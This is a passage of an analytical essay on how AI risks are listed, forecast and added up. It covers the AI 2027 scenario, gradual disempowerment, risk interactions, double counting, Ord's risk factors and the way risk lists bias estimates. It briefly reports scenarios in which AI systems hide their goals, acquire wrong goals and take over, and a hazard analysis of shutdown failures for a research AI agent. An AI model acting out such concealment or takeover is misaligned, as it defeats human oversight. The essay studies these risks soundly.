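| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
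| Leading company's head start over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, events that the story places at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would take 49 months and happen in mid-2029. They were grading their own predictions, and the result depends on how the predictions are weighted. The 65% figure gives each type of prediction equal weight, while a simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%.

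They also admitted an error in a graph they had shared. Progress in the length of coding tasks was at 66% of the pace on the faulty graph, but 104% of the pace on a corrected one.

In the story, AI is speeding up research on algorithms by a factor of 1.9 at the end of 2026. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought actual progress was well behind the story on this measure. By November, METR had estimated the overall speed-up at Anthropic to be a factor of about two. That figure covers all progress in capabilities, not only in algorithms, so the comparison is loose. Even so, this central part of the story looks much closer to schedule at the end of 2026 than it did at the start.

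### What can a reader infer from one story?

The whole story is not likely to come true. At the time of the interview, Kokotajlo gave about a 20% chance of expert-level AI by the end of 2027. Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI systems acquire in the story. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 2–4%, before counting the theft, the leak or the committee. Every added detail lowers the probability further, even when it makes the story more convincing. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging a more detailed story to be more probable.

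The individual events in a scenario can be worth considering even if the scenario as a whole is unlikely. Readers can ask of each event whether the ending would change without it. On the view of Lifland, a co-author, removing the biological weapon that kills people in 2030 wouldn't change the outcome, because it is already settled once AI systems with the wrong goals are running everything. He also puts the chance that such systems would kill all humans below 50%. The theft of the model does affect the ending, because the committee could have paused for longer if China had stayed far behind. This is an argument for work on securing models against theft, and it holds even if the year isn't 2027.

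Readers can also draw lessons the authors did not intend. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* argues that people broadly took it as a recommendation, and as a warning more about competition with China than about unsafe AI. It cites an interview with US Vice President JD Vance, who had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether, given the arms race, the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know. An official might speed up American development if worried mostly about the theft, or slow it down if worried mostly about the sabotage.

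The team has since written a scenario about the policy it would prefer. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China make a verifiable deal that delays superintelligence until 2040 (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). Rodriguez and Cox (2026) stress that the scenario is a proposal, not a prediction.

### Does a set of stories solve the problem?

Planners who consider several contrasting futures are less likely to mistake one of them for the truth, but they still need probabilities to decide on anything expensive. Suppose a precaution costs £10 million and prevents £100 million of damage, but only if AI progress accelerates sharply. It is worth buying if the chance of that is more than 10%. An official with five futures and no probabilities might assume each has a one-in-five chance and buy it. If the real chance is 2%, the expected benefit is only £2 million.

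An official who insists on measures that help in every future makes the opposite mistake. Training and international cooperation easily meet that standard, but a costly defence against a single catastrophic future never will, however severe the catastrophe. Scenario planning without probabilities therefore favours cheap, general measures and may neglect the specialised safety work that would matter most in the worst future.

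The futures in a set can also all omit the same possibility. No future in the 2023 British set scores above 3 for cooperation, so officials could not use it to explore a world in which countries work closely together. GO-Science acknowledges that its 2026 futures generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely used, although laws, costs or distrust could prevent this. Both endings of *AI 2027* depend on AI automating programming by 2027, so someone who doubts that will doubt both. And writers who look for turning points may overlook a slow, cumulative loss of human influence because it has no turning point.

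Different organisations' scenarios are also not independent of one another. In the British "Take-Off" future of 2026, AI systems hide their goals while the United States and China race and neglect safety, much as in *AI 2027*. This similarity is not independent confirmation, because the field is small. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, consulted other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, for the five stories in *The future of AI*, which were chosen for diversity as well as plausibility. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, contributed to the OECD paper and recommended *AI 2027* to readers. Lifland was an informal reviewer of the *International AI Safety Report*.

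Detailed stories by people who disagree would be more informative than several brief ones from the same team, because each author would have to defend a different sequence of events. The AI Futures Project planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives to its story. Some people submitted alternatives, but Lifland told AXRP that they were less exciting than the team had hoped.

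## Do separate entries hide how risks interact?

Risks interact when one changes the likelihood or severity of another. A scenario writer has to decide how each event affects the next, but someone compiling a flat list does not. Critics think leaving out these interactions is dangerous, because a government could fund work on every entry and still be unprepared for a disaster that no single entry describes. There are at least four kinds of interaction, and they call for different precautions.

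### Four kinds of interaction

Two risks have a common cause when the same thing makes both more likely. Suppose hospitals, banks and power companies all use software written by one coding model, and each sector has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious software failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 1 in a million. If every failure comes from the same flaw in the shared model, the chance is 1 in 100. A list with an accurate entry for each sector would look the same in both cases, but having the sectors use different models would only help much in the second.

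The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 people, treats AI itself as a common cause. It uses a formula from national security, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, and warns that AI may raise all three factors at once. Attackers become more capable, complex systems hide more weaknesses, and defenders have less time to respond. If each factor rose by half, the risk would be 1.5³, or about 3.4 times as high. (The figures are invented, and the workshops produced expert opinion, not measurements.)

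In a cascade, one harm sets off the next. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) imagines an AI-driven cyberattack that blacks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets then crash, and riots follow. A financial regulator who works only from an entry on market instability might never ask how long the exchanges can run without grid power.

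One risk can also weaken the defence against another without causing it. In the same story, years of deepfakes and disinformation have deepened social divisions and destroyed trust, so governments struggle to restore order after the blackout. Someone who judged disinformation only by the damage it does in an ordinary year would underestimate the risk.

A safeguard that lowers one risk may raise another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of a state that taxes AI profits and shares the money with people who have lost their jobs. The payments reduce poverty, but they also make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Governments have historically listened to citizens partly because they needed that revenue. In a list with separate entries for unemployment and the concentration of power, the payments would count as progress on unemployment,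 but nothing would prompt anyone to record their effect on power.

### How many links are there to check?

The 24 entries in the MIT repository form 276 possible pairs and 2,024 possible groups of three. A panel that spent ten minutes on each would need 46 hours for the pairs and another 337 hours for the groups of three. The estimate for pairs assumes one question per pair, but the effect of cyberattacks on disinformation, for example, is a separate question from the effect of disinformation on cyberattacks.

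Most of these links are probably weak, so the practical problem is to find the few that matter. Jackson and colleagues conclude that current risk modelling methods can't handle the number of variables and changing interactions needed to cover the full range of AI risks. It may therefore be reasonable for an author to leave the links out. The omission matters most if the worst outcomes come from combinations of risks, which is the conclusion of two influential arguments.

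### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually wear down society's ability to recover, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where emissions that seem minor individually add up to a serious problem.

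The story of the three-continent blackout illustrates accumulative existential risk. It is set in 2040, after AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, economic instability and rights violations have all grown worse together. Lists usually file these under ethical or social risks and treat existential risk separately. Kasirzadeh calls the result "the risk fragmentation problem", in which specialists in each kind of risk use their own terms and methods, and dangers build up in the gaps between their fields. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

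Historians could object that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that past civilisations were far less connected than today's, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The example supports the claim that shocks spread quickly, but not that the world can't recover from them, since most economies did recover.

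A second objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh regards the complexity as a strength because it is closer to reality, and calls for computer simulations and for monitoring to detect when a system is close to a critical threshold. But researchers don't yet know, as Kasirzadeh concedes, how different feedback loops interact or which signals would give early warning, so a government that accepted the argument would not yet know what to measure.

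The story also has a weakness as an argument about lists. In theory, a modest shock could bring down a fragile enough society, but the trigger in the story is a simultaneous attack on the power supply of three continents. That would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, and most lists would already include it under cyberattacks. The accumulated damage explains why the world fails to recover. That is a good reason to spend money on resilience as well as on preventing attacks, but it doesn't show that small harms could end civilisation by themselves.

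### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system tries to seize power. They observe that economies, states and cultures currently serve people's interests fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but the systems also depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, so companies need people both as workers and as customers.

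If AI does most of the work, this dependence weakens. Companies that keep humans in charge of decisions lose business to those that don't, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or respect their votes. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their people. The comparison is an inference from political science, and no country has yet relied mainly on AI revenue.

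The interactions make the process hard to stop. The state can restrain companies, and culture can restrain the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can also run the other way. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its wealth to shape government policy and public attitudes. AI companies could likewise use their profits to win looser rules, which would bring them more profits. People might end up comfortable but without influence, or unable to afford land, energy and food because AI systems can make more profitable use of the same resources.

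This argument supports different safety work than the usual lists do. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities would not detect the process, because every system might be doing what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of the economy that goes to AI, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how far people can still understand the law. They also want researchers to study how a change in one of these areas affects the others. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and they don't estimate its probability.

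Gradual loss of control is hard to draw as a flowchart. Chin describes it as a non-linear risk with many agents, but Chin's flowchart follows one economic route, in which AI spreads, displaces workers and leaves people unable to pay for basic needs. A policymaker who used only the flowchart would see the case for income support but miss the argument that such support could weaken democracy.

### Would people push back?

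The main published objection applies to both arguments. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that the feedback in both accounts only makes matters worse. In Kasirzadeh's account, for example, citizens resist surveillance, but governments respond by watching them more closely. Jedlička thinks this leaves out strikes, political movements, new laws and other organised opposition, which have often changed how societies use a technology. On this view, both accounts extend current trends too mechanically, and the future will probably have more turning points than either allows.

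A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose that automation increases a company's political influence, and that the company uses this influence to bring about further automation equal to a fraction *g* of the first round. If every later round works the same way, the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

times the original amount. When *g* is 0.5, the loop doubles the effect. When it is 0.9, the effect is ten times as large, and when it is 1 or more, the effect grows without limit. Pushback lowers *g*. If it is strong enough to make *g* equal to −0.5, so that each round provokes a reaction half its size, the total effect is only two-thirds of the original. Whether disempowerment runs away or settles down therefore depends on the strength of the links, and none of these authors has measured it.

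Kulveit and colleagues do consider opposition. They expect people who resist to lose ground to competitors who don't, and they think AI-assisted policing could make protest less effective. Their argument needs this to hold in most powerful countries at once, which is a strong assumption. Jedlička has shown that the outcome isn't inevitable, but not that it is unlikely.

Opposition would not necessarily make the world safer, either. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause severe social conflict before it exists, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a sound bank. Adding only the calming effects of opposition to a map would make it as one-sided as leaving opposition out.

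### Attempts to record the links

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to map the whole debate about catastrophic AI risk. The team built on a 2019 diagram of researchers' main disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. They reviewed the literature, consulted experts and produced software in which users can enter probabilities. The map connects routes to advanced AI, the speed of progress, the effects of safety research and different kinds of failure.

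An arrow in this map means that learning about one thing should change the estimate of another. The first doesn't always cause the second, so a funder can't assume that acting on the first will change the second. The map also has no loops, so it is poorly suited to arguments that risks reinforce each other.

Getting numbers from experts proved harder than drawing the map. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains that researchers disputed central terms or understood them differently, so two experts could give probabilities for the same question and mean different things. The team therefore began with a more basic exercise, in which people sort cards bearing AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. At the time of writing, the team had tried this only internally. It also thought the map might be more valuable than any estimates.

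In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) later used language models to turn written arguments, including Carlsmith's, into Bayesian networks in minutes instead of weeks. Meyer acknowledges that the extraction is imperfect and the validation preliminary. Even a perfect extraction would show only what an author believes about the links.

STPA, the engineering method that examines commands and feedback, has produced more specific results on a smaller scale. After *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) explored its use in developing image generators, Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to a hypothetical AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for the same situation. Mylius looked for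 causes of failure that the sketch had not made explicit and found several kinds:

| Kind of cause | Example in general terms |
|---|---|
| Organisational | Security staff lack the authority to enforce a shutdown |
| Operational | Pressure to finish research conflicts with safety rules |
| Human | The designers wrongly assume that nobody can sway a reviewer's judgement |
| Technical | A safety function contains a software bug |
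| Feedback | Nobody checks whether a safety command worked |

Several of these causes are dangerous mainly in combination. Commercial pressure might do little harm if security staff could overrule the research managers, and the security staff's lack of authority might never matter without that pressure. An analyst who tested only the AI model would find neither problem.

The comparison is not a fair test of the methods. Mylius notes that the earlier sketch was never meant to be exhaustive and that other systematic methods might find the same causes. The analysis was also a paper exercise that followed only one of 18 hazards, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. The best practical evidence comes from outside AI safety. In a Google pilot on service reliability, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. Google says that finding them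 earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, respondents chose the risk they thought most likely to cause a crisis that year. Misinformation came fifth, harmful outcomes of AI eighth and cyber insecurity ninth. AI could contribute to all three, but a ranking of separate entries doesn't show this. The Forum also publishes a map of the connections between global risks, based on the links that more than 1,300 surveyed experts perceive. A widely discussed link may therefore look stronger on the map than one that few people have noticed.

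Reviewers of the United Kingdom's national risk assessment have raised the same concern about an official list. In 2021, a House of Lords committee criticised the government for paying too little attention to how risks combine and cascade. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method, also recommended more work on interdependence, and the public inquiry into Covid-19 later made a similar criticism. These reviews cover every kind of national emergency, so applying their lessons to AI is an inference. The reviewers also made expert judgements about the process, and did not measure how much better prepared the government would have been if it had mapped the links between risks.

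None of these projects measured the strength of a link between two AI risks. Engineers can do this for some other systems, such as a power grid, where they can use records to trace which parts failed after a power station did. The Forum's map and the workshops behind *Converging Risks* record expert opinion, which is useful for deciding where to look. The probabilities that a user types into the MTAIR software are less reliable than expert opinion unless evidence supports them. They show how a conclusion would change if a link were strong, but a funder who treated them as findings would be worse off than one who had only the list.

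### Is the list to blame?

People who make lists mostly accept that risks interact. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) draws on 86 papers to define 13 categories of risk, which it calls "distinct but interconnected". It warns that the connections could make the risks more likely and more severe, and offers the taxonomy as groundwork for assessing them. It also lists 50 sources of risk separately, which helps with mapping the connections because a source that contributes to several risks is a common cause.

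The attempts to map links between risks support this defence. MTAIR ran into trouble partly because experts did not share a vocabulary, which a good list can help provide. Even Mylius's analysis began with a list of hazards. A list can also include a combination as its own entry once somebody has described it, as Chin did with gradual loss of control. Neither a list nor a diagram can include combinations that nobody has thought of.

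The defence is weaker when an organisation uses the list to divide up work. If each entry has its own team and budget, nobody may be responsible for a link between two entries, and a team may get credit for a safeguard that makes another team's problem worse. The longer an organisation works this way, the harder it becomes to add the links. Most of the fault lies in stopping at the list without studying how the risks interact, but giving each entry its own team makes this more likely.

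An organisation could do better without examining all 276 pairs. It could ask four questions about each entry: what else shares its causes, what harms it could set off, which defences it weakens, and what the safeguards against it might make worse. For 24 entries that is 96 questions, and the answers would show where a detailed pathway model is worth building. No organisation has published a test of whether asking these questions changes which safety work it funds.

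## Do overlapping entries lead to double counting?

If one risk can cause another, the same disaster may appear under both entries, and anyone who adds the entries together will count it twice. Evidence can also be double counted when several lists repeat one source and readers take the lists for independent opinions. Jackson and colleagues note that the MIT repository includes "many overlapping entries", so readers have many chances to make both mistakes, though it is harder to establish whether anyone does.

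### Adding two entries

The chance that at least one of two events happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term subtracts the cases counted in both of the first two. Suppose, using invented figures, that in a given year a country has a 6% chance of serious harm from flawed AI-written code, a 5% chance of a serious infrastructure outage, and a 3% chance of both together, because flawed code causes some of the outages. The two entries add up to 11%, but the chance of at least one is 8%. That includes 3% for harm from code without an outage, 2% for outages with other causes, and 3% for outages caused by flawed code.

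If any of these events would cost £100 million, the plain sum gives an expected loss of £11 million a year, but the correct figure is £8 million. A precaution that prevented the whole loss for £9 million a year would therefore appear to save £2 million a year when it would actually lose £1 million.

An analyst who doesn't know the overlap can still put limits on the total. The total is 6% if every outage comes from flawed code and 11% if none does. Assuming outages and flawed code are independent gives 10.7%, which is almost as wrong as the plain sum of 11%.

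Adding overlapping entries can give up to twice the true total with two entries, and up to 24 times the true total with 24. The exact formula for 24 entries has 2²⁴ − 1, or about 16.8 million, terms because it needs the overlap of every possible combination. Kaplan and Garrick avoid the problem by requiring that no event appear in two rows of the table, which makes a plain sum correct.

### Where the overlap comes from

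Two entries sometimes describe nearly the same risk. The MIT taxonomy has separate subdomains for unfair discrimination and unequal performance across groups. A recruitment system that rejects qualified women more often than qualified men fits both. If two entries covered exactly the same cases, adding their risk estimates would count that risk twice, and the list's author should merge them.

A list that puts causes next to their effects is harder to deal with. In Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy, the description of power centralisation ends with "increased societal inequality", and the next subdomain is increased inequality. The description of competitive dynamics includes the release of unsafe and error-prone systems, and unreliable systems also have their own entry. Merging these entries would be a mistake because a cause and its effect may need different remedies, so the list's author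 has to keep both, record the link between them, and count the damage once.

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, criticise the repository for this mixture because some of its domains, such as the one on AI system safety, failures and limitations, can also be seen as causes. The criticism is fair, since Slattery and colleagues themselves describe the domain taxonomy as covering resulting harms in one place and both hazards and harms in another.

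Gipiškis and colleagues propose separate taxonomies for harms and sources of risk. This makes it easier to see which sources lead to which harms, but some entries still overlap. A scam that uses a deepfake of someone's boss would fit their headings for deception, manipulation and criminal activities.

Other published lists also mix causes and harms. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, cite a Microsoft taxonomy that classifies inadequate fail-safes as a harm. They also cite a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that lists security breaches alongside monetary loss. A breach that cost a bank money would count under both. Pownall and Kanayama warn that such confusion may lead to misguided laws and to companies neglecting present harms, but they give no example of this happening. Their complaint is also partly about timing, since they use "harm" for damage that has already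 happened and "risk" for damage still to come.

Two fields can also list the same event under different names. Biosecurity specialists would classify a pandemic that someone started with AI help as an engineered pandemic, while AI specialists would classify it as AI misuse. If a health ministry and a technology ministry each cite the full risk in a budget request, the treasury will see it twice. Each ministry might instead leave the risk to the other.

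The Delphi survey of 272 experts had overlapping entries within a single list. Saeri and colleagues concede that an AI system that helps to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". They meant the weapons entry to cover harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and the capabilities entry to cover harm that could come from misuse, an AI system with the wrong goals, or an accident. But a model that can design a virus poses both kinds of danger.

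Research on AI ethics and research on AI safety also overlap. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) sorts the risks in the ethics literature into 60 detailed categories and those in the safety literature into 56. Both literatures cover malicious use, for instance, and badly specified system requirements. A funder who added the two lists together would get 116 categories, with some risks counted twice.

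When several frameworks repeat one source, readers count the same evidence twice. Gipiškis and colleagues say they largely adopted their headings for direct harms from two earlier documents, including NIST's profile of generative AI. A reader who finds privacy in all three has at most two independent opinions that it belongs there. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that merely discussed somebody else's framework, which removes the most obvious repeats. A framework that adapts an earlier one could still qualify, so their 74 frameworks can't be treated as 74 independent opinions. The addition formula doesn't correct for this, so someone has to trace which frameworks borrowed from others.

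### Safeguards that get too little credit

Overlap can also make a safeguard look less valuable than it is. If independent review halves all the harm from flawed code in the example above, the true total falls from 8% to 5%, a reduction of three percentage points. A team responsible only for outages sees its own figure fall from 5% to 3.5%, so it credits the review with half of that reduction. If the team responsible for AI-written code also reports its reduction, from 6% to 3%, and somebody adds the two, the review appears to reduce the total by 4.5 points instead of three.

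Undervaluing measures that reduce several risks is probably the more serious mistake for AI, because one model can contribute to so many of them. Saeri and colleagues observe that a single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so filters on its output or better protection against theft could reduce several risks. A funder who counts only the effect of such a measure on cyberattacks may choose a narrower defence instead.

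Experts in the survey estimated, on average, that cost-effective precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities, nine for weapons and cyberattacks, and eight for AI systems that pursue conflicting goals. Adding these to get 27 points would be wrong because the same averted attack could be counted in all three figures, but using only one figure could leave out much of the reduction. Nobody can work out from the answers which measure would be responsible for the reduction, because Saeri and colleagues described the precautions only briefly and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies.

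### Ord's risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), distinguishes existential risks from risk factors, which makes it possible to value the causes of a disaster without listing them as further disasters. He defines an existential risk as something, such as an engineered pandemic, that could itself cause an existential catastrophe. A risk factor is anything that makes such a catastrophe more likely. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* calls anything that makes one less likely a "security factor".

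Ord measures a risk factor by asking how far the total risk would fall without it. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he guesses that removing the chance of war between great powers would remove about a tenth of all existential risk over the coming century. He puts the total at one in six, so war accounts for about 1.7 percentage points. That is far more than his estimate for asteroids, although people who worry about existential risk tend to see asteroid research, but not diplomacy, as part of their field. Epidemiologists do the same when they assign each death to one disease and then ask how many deaths would not happen if nobody smoked.

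Ord points out that the shares of risk attributed to different risk factors need not add up to the total risk. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if two great powers are at war and one of them has an engineered virus. Ending the war removes the whole risk, and so does destroying the virus. Either measure deserves full credit if it is the only one taken, but if both are taken, the second removes no further risk. A funder who added the two shares together would count the same risk twice.

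The calculation is different when entries describe separate risks rather than overlapping ones. If two independent disasters each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 19%. Preventing one of them lowers that chance by nine percentage points, because in one case in 100 both would have happened. Preventing the other as well removes the remaining ten.

*The Precipice* has drawn an objection to the distinction itself. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* argues that the two are much the same in probability theory. If war makes a catastrophe more likely, then learning of a catastrophe also makes it more likely that there was a war, since both statements amount to

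P(war and catastrophe) > P(war) × P(catastrophe)

This is correct, but Ord asks what would happen if people removed the factor, and that effect runs in only one direction. Smoking and lung cancer are correlated, yet a cure for lung cancer wouldn't stop people from smoking. Another part of the objection is that one thing can be both a risk and a risk factor. Ord would agree, since he puts climate change at about 0.1% as an existential risk and between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor.

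Total risk is also an imperfect measure. EA Forum's *total existential risk* mentions AI as a technology that adds to the danger but could also bring humanity closer to its potential, a benefit that total risk doesn't count.

Ord doubts that combinations of disasters add much to the total risk. Two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance will both happen only 1 time in 10,000. For the combination to matter, the events must have a common cause, or one must make the other much more likely. Ord says he has struggled to find a large combined risk from climate change and pandemics, but that few people have tried, and he would welcome the scariest cases anyone can put together. Some may involve AI, such as the shared coding model in the previous section.

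Ord also worries that the idea of risk factors will scatter people's efforts. Almost anything worthwhile, including better schools, might lower existential risk a little, so people could use the concept to justify whatever they already wanted to do. He thinks many of the best opportunities are in specific risks that few people work on.

### What the number of entries shows

Readers of a catalogue with 1,725 entries may treat a subject's share of the entries as a measure of its importance. Suppose 40 frameworks mention privacy and each divides it into three entries, while two frameworks mention a new danger and give it one entry each. Privacy then has 120 entries and the new danger has two. This 60 to 1 ratio reflects how many frameworks mention each subject and how finely they divide it. It doesn't measure how likely either harm is or how much damage it would do.

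The count also depends on which technology each framework covers. Of the 74 frameworks in the MIT repository, 13 concern large language models and ten concern generative AI, but only four concern artificial general intelligence. Problems with chatbots therefore have more chances to be counted than problems with systems that don't exist yet.

Slattery and colleagues nevertheless suggest that regulators could use the repository's causal labels to target their work, with training requirements for the 37% of risks that come from human decisions and technical standards for the 42% that come from AI systems. The labels are a reasonable guide to the type of remedy, but the percentages are not a sound basis for dividing a budget between remedies, because they reflect how framework writers tend to list risks rather than how much effort each remedy deserves.

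### Does anyone add the entries up?

Overlapping entries lead to double counting only if someone adds them up, and many authors never intended their lists to be used that way. Slattery and colleagues found that many taxonomies put coverage ahead of keeping categories separate. Gipiškis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their own categories overlap, but believe that completeness matters more than organisation. This is sensible for a checklist, because reading about the same hazard twice takes an engineer only a few extra minutes, whereas missing it could lead them to release a dangerous system.

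Forcing every risk into a single category can make some risks harder to find. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) notes that many risks span several categories. It tested a language model by having it sort the MIT repository's entries and comparing the result with the human coding. One entry was about somebody using a well-designed system for a purpose its creators did not intend. The language model put it under malicious actors and misuse, whereas the MIT team had put it under AI system safety. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who looked in only one of the two categories could miss the entry.

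Clear public cases of anyone adding up overlapping AI risks are hard to find. The most tempting figures to add come from the Delphi survey, whose experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Adding those chances gives at least 180%, which is impossible. Treating the risks as independent gives at least an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. If the catastrophes overlap as much as they can, the figure could be as low as 21.5%, the chance for the highest single risk. Saeri and colleagues made none of these calculations, and they warn that they did not assess the joint probability and that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

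When experts chose their top concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. An expert worried about AI-made viruses could have chosen either entry or both. The share who chose at least one could therefore be anywhere from 26.8% to 48.4%, and the exact figure can't be worked out from the published percentages. The overlap makes the result harder to interpret, though nobody has shown that it misdirected any money.

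The shortage of examples is only weak evidence that the mistake is rare, since companies seldom publish their internal risk registers or explain how they set their safety budgets. When only two entries overlap, double counting is a small error compared with the other uncertainties. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his figures are meant to show the right order of magnitude. An overlap that turns 8% into 11% is well within that margin, but an overlap across 20 entries may not be.

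An organisation that needs a total can keep its overlapping catalogue for finding risks, then sort the results into events that don't overlap before calculating anything, as with the three parts of the 8% above. This avoids double counting in the total, but the estimates that go into it may still be skewed. In experiments described in the next section, people judged an event more probable when a list split it into several entries, even though nobody had asked them to add anything.

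## Does the way risks are grouped change how much weight they get?

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people judge a danger partly by how a list presents it. People tend to underestimate the probability of causes that the list leaves out (pruning bias). They also change their estimates and budgets when the same options are grouped differently (partition dependence). If AI safety funders react the same way, whoever writes the headings of a risk report has some influence over which work they fund.

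Nearly all the experiments concern subjects other than AI, such as cars, the weather and student grants. The evidence on AI comes from surveys that asked about it in different words or formats, not from studies that rearranged the entries in a list.

### A car that won't start

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the task. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems", and the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. In the instructions, the researchers warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

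| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First short tree (29 students) | Second short tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "other". When a shorter tree left out those three named causes, "other" should have risen to 46.8%, but students gave it only 14%. Most of the missing 33 points went to the battery and the fuel system, which were still listed. With the second short tree, "other" should have reached 61.1% but got only 22.7%.

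The two groups differed only in the drawing they saw, yet their answers can't both be right, and they may both be wrong. In a second study, people who saw a short tree also judged it less likely overall that a car would fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore reduce concern about the whole problem as well as distort the comparison between its parts.

Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did the same task. The 16 who saw the first short tree gave "other" 21.5%, but the answers of the 13 who saw the full tree implied that it should have received 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. The mechanics did a little better than that suggests, since they moved about 41% of the missing probability to "other" and the students moved only 16%. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance.

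The researchers also tested the opposite change in the 1978 experiments. When they presented one branch as two, people judged the problems it covered to be more important. Adding detail to the tree without adding branches had only small effects. If the same is true of AI risk lists, giving a risk its own line would make it seem more important than describing it at greater length would.

These results cast doubt on Kaplan and Garrick's solution to incomplete lists, which was to add a row for "other" with its own probability. The mechanics gave that row about half the probability it should have had, even though they repaired the machine every day. An analyst estimating unlisted risks from AI knows far less about what might be missing and would probably do no better, though nobody has tested this.

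### Why would a list have this effect?

The 1978 researchers attributed the result to memory. People judge a cause to be common if they can easily think of examples, and seeing a branch on the page brings its examples to mind. But other explanations are possible. Someone whose tree has no branch for the starting system might file a worn starter motor under "battery". Students might also assume that an expert who drew a tree had included everything important, whatever the instructions said.

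In *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?* (1994), J. Edward Russo and Karen Kolzow tested the competing explanations and concluded that both memory and ambiguous labels contribute. Ambiguity is likely to matter for lists of AI risks, where many entries overlap. An expert who finds no entry for AI-designed viruses may put them under cyberattacks or dangerous capabilities instead of "other".

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, written *s*, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

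P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A is split into two parts that don't overlap, support usually rises:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an official is asked how likely AI is to cause the next major blackout. "AI" has a support of 2 and "something else" has a support of 8, so the official says 20%. If the question instead names faulty AI-written code and AI-assisted attacks, and each has a support of 1.5, the answer rises to 3/11, or 27%. If the question keeps "AI" as a single item but names storms, worn-out equipment and sabotage as the alternatives, their support might total 12. The official would then say 2/14, or 14%, even though neither change in wording adds any evidence.

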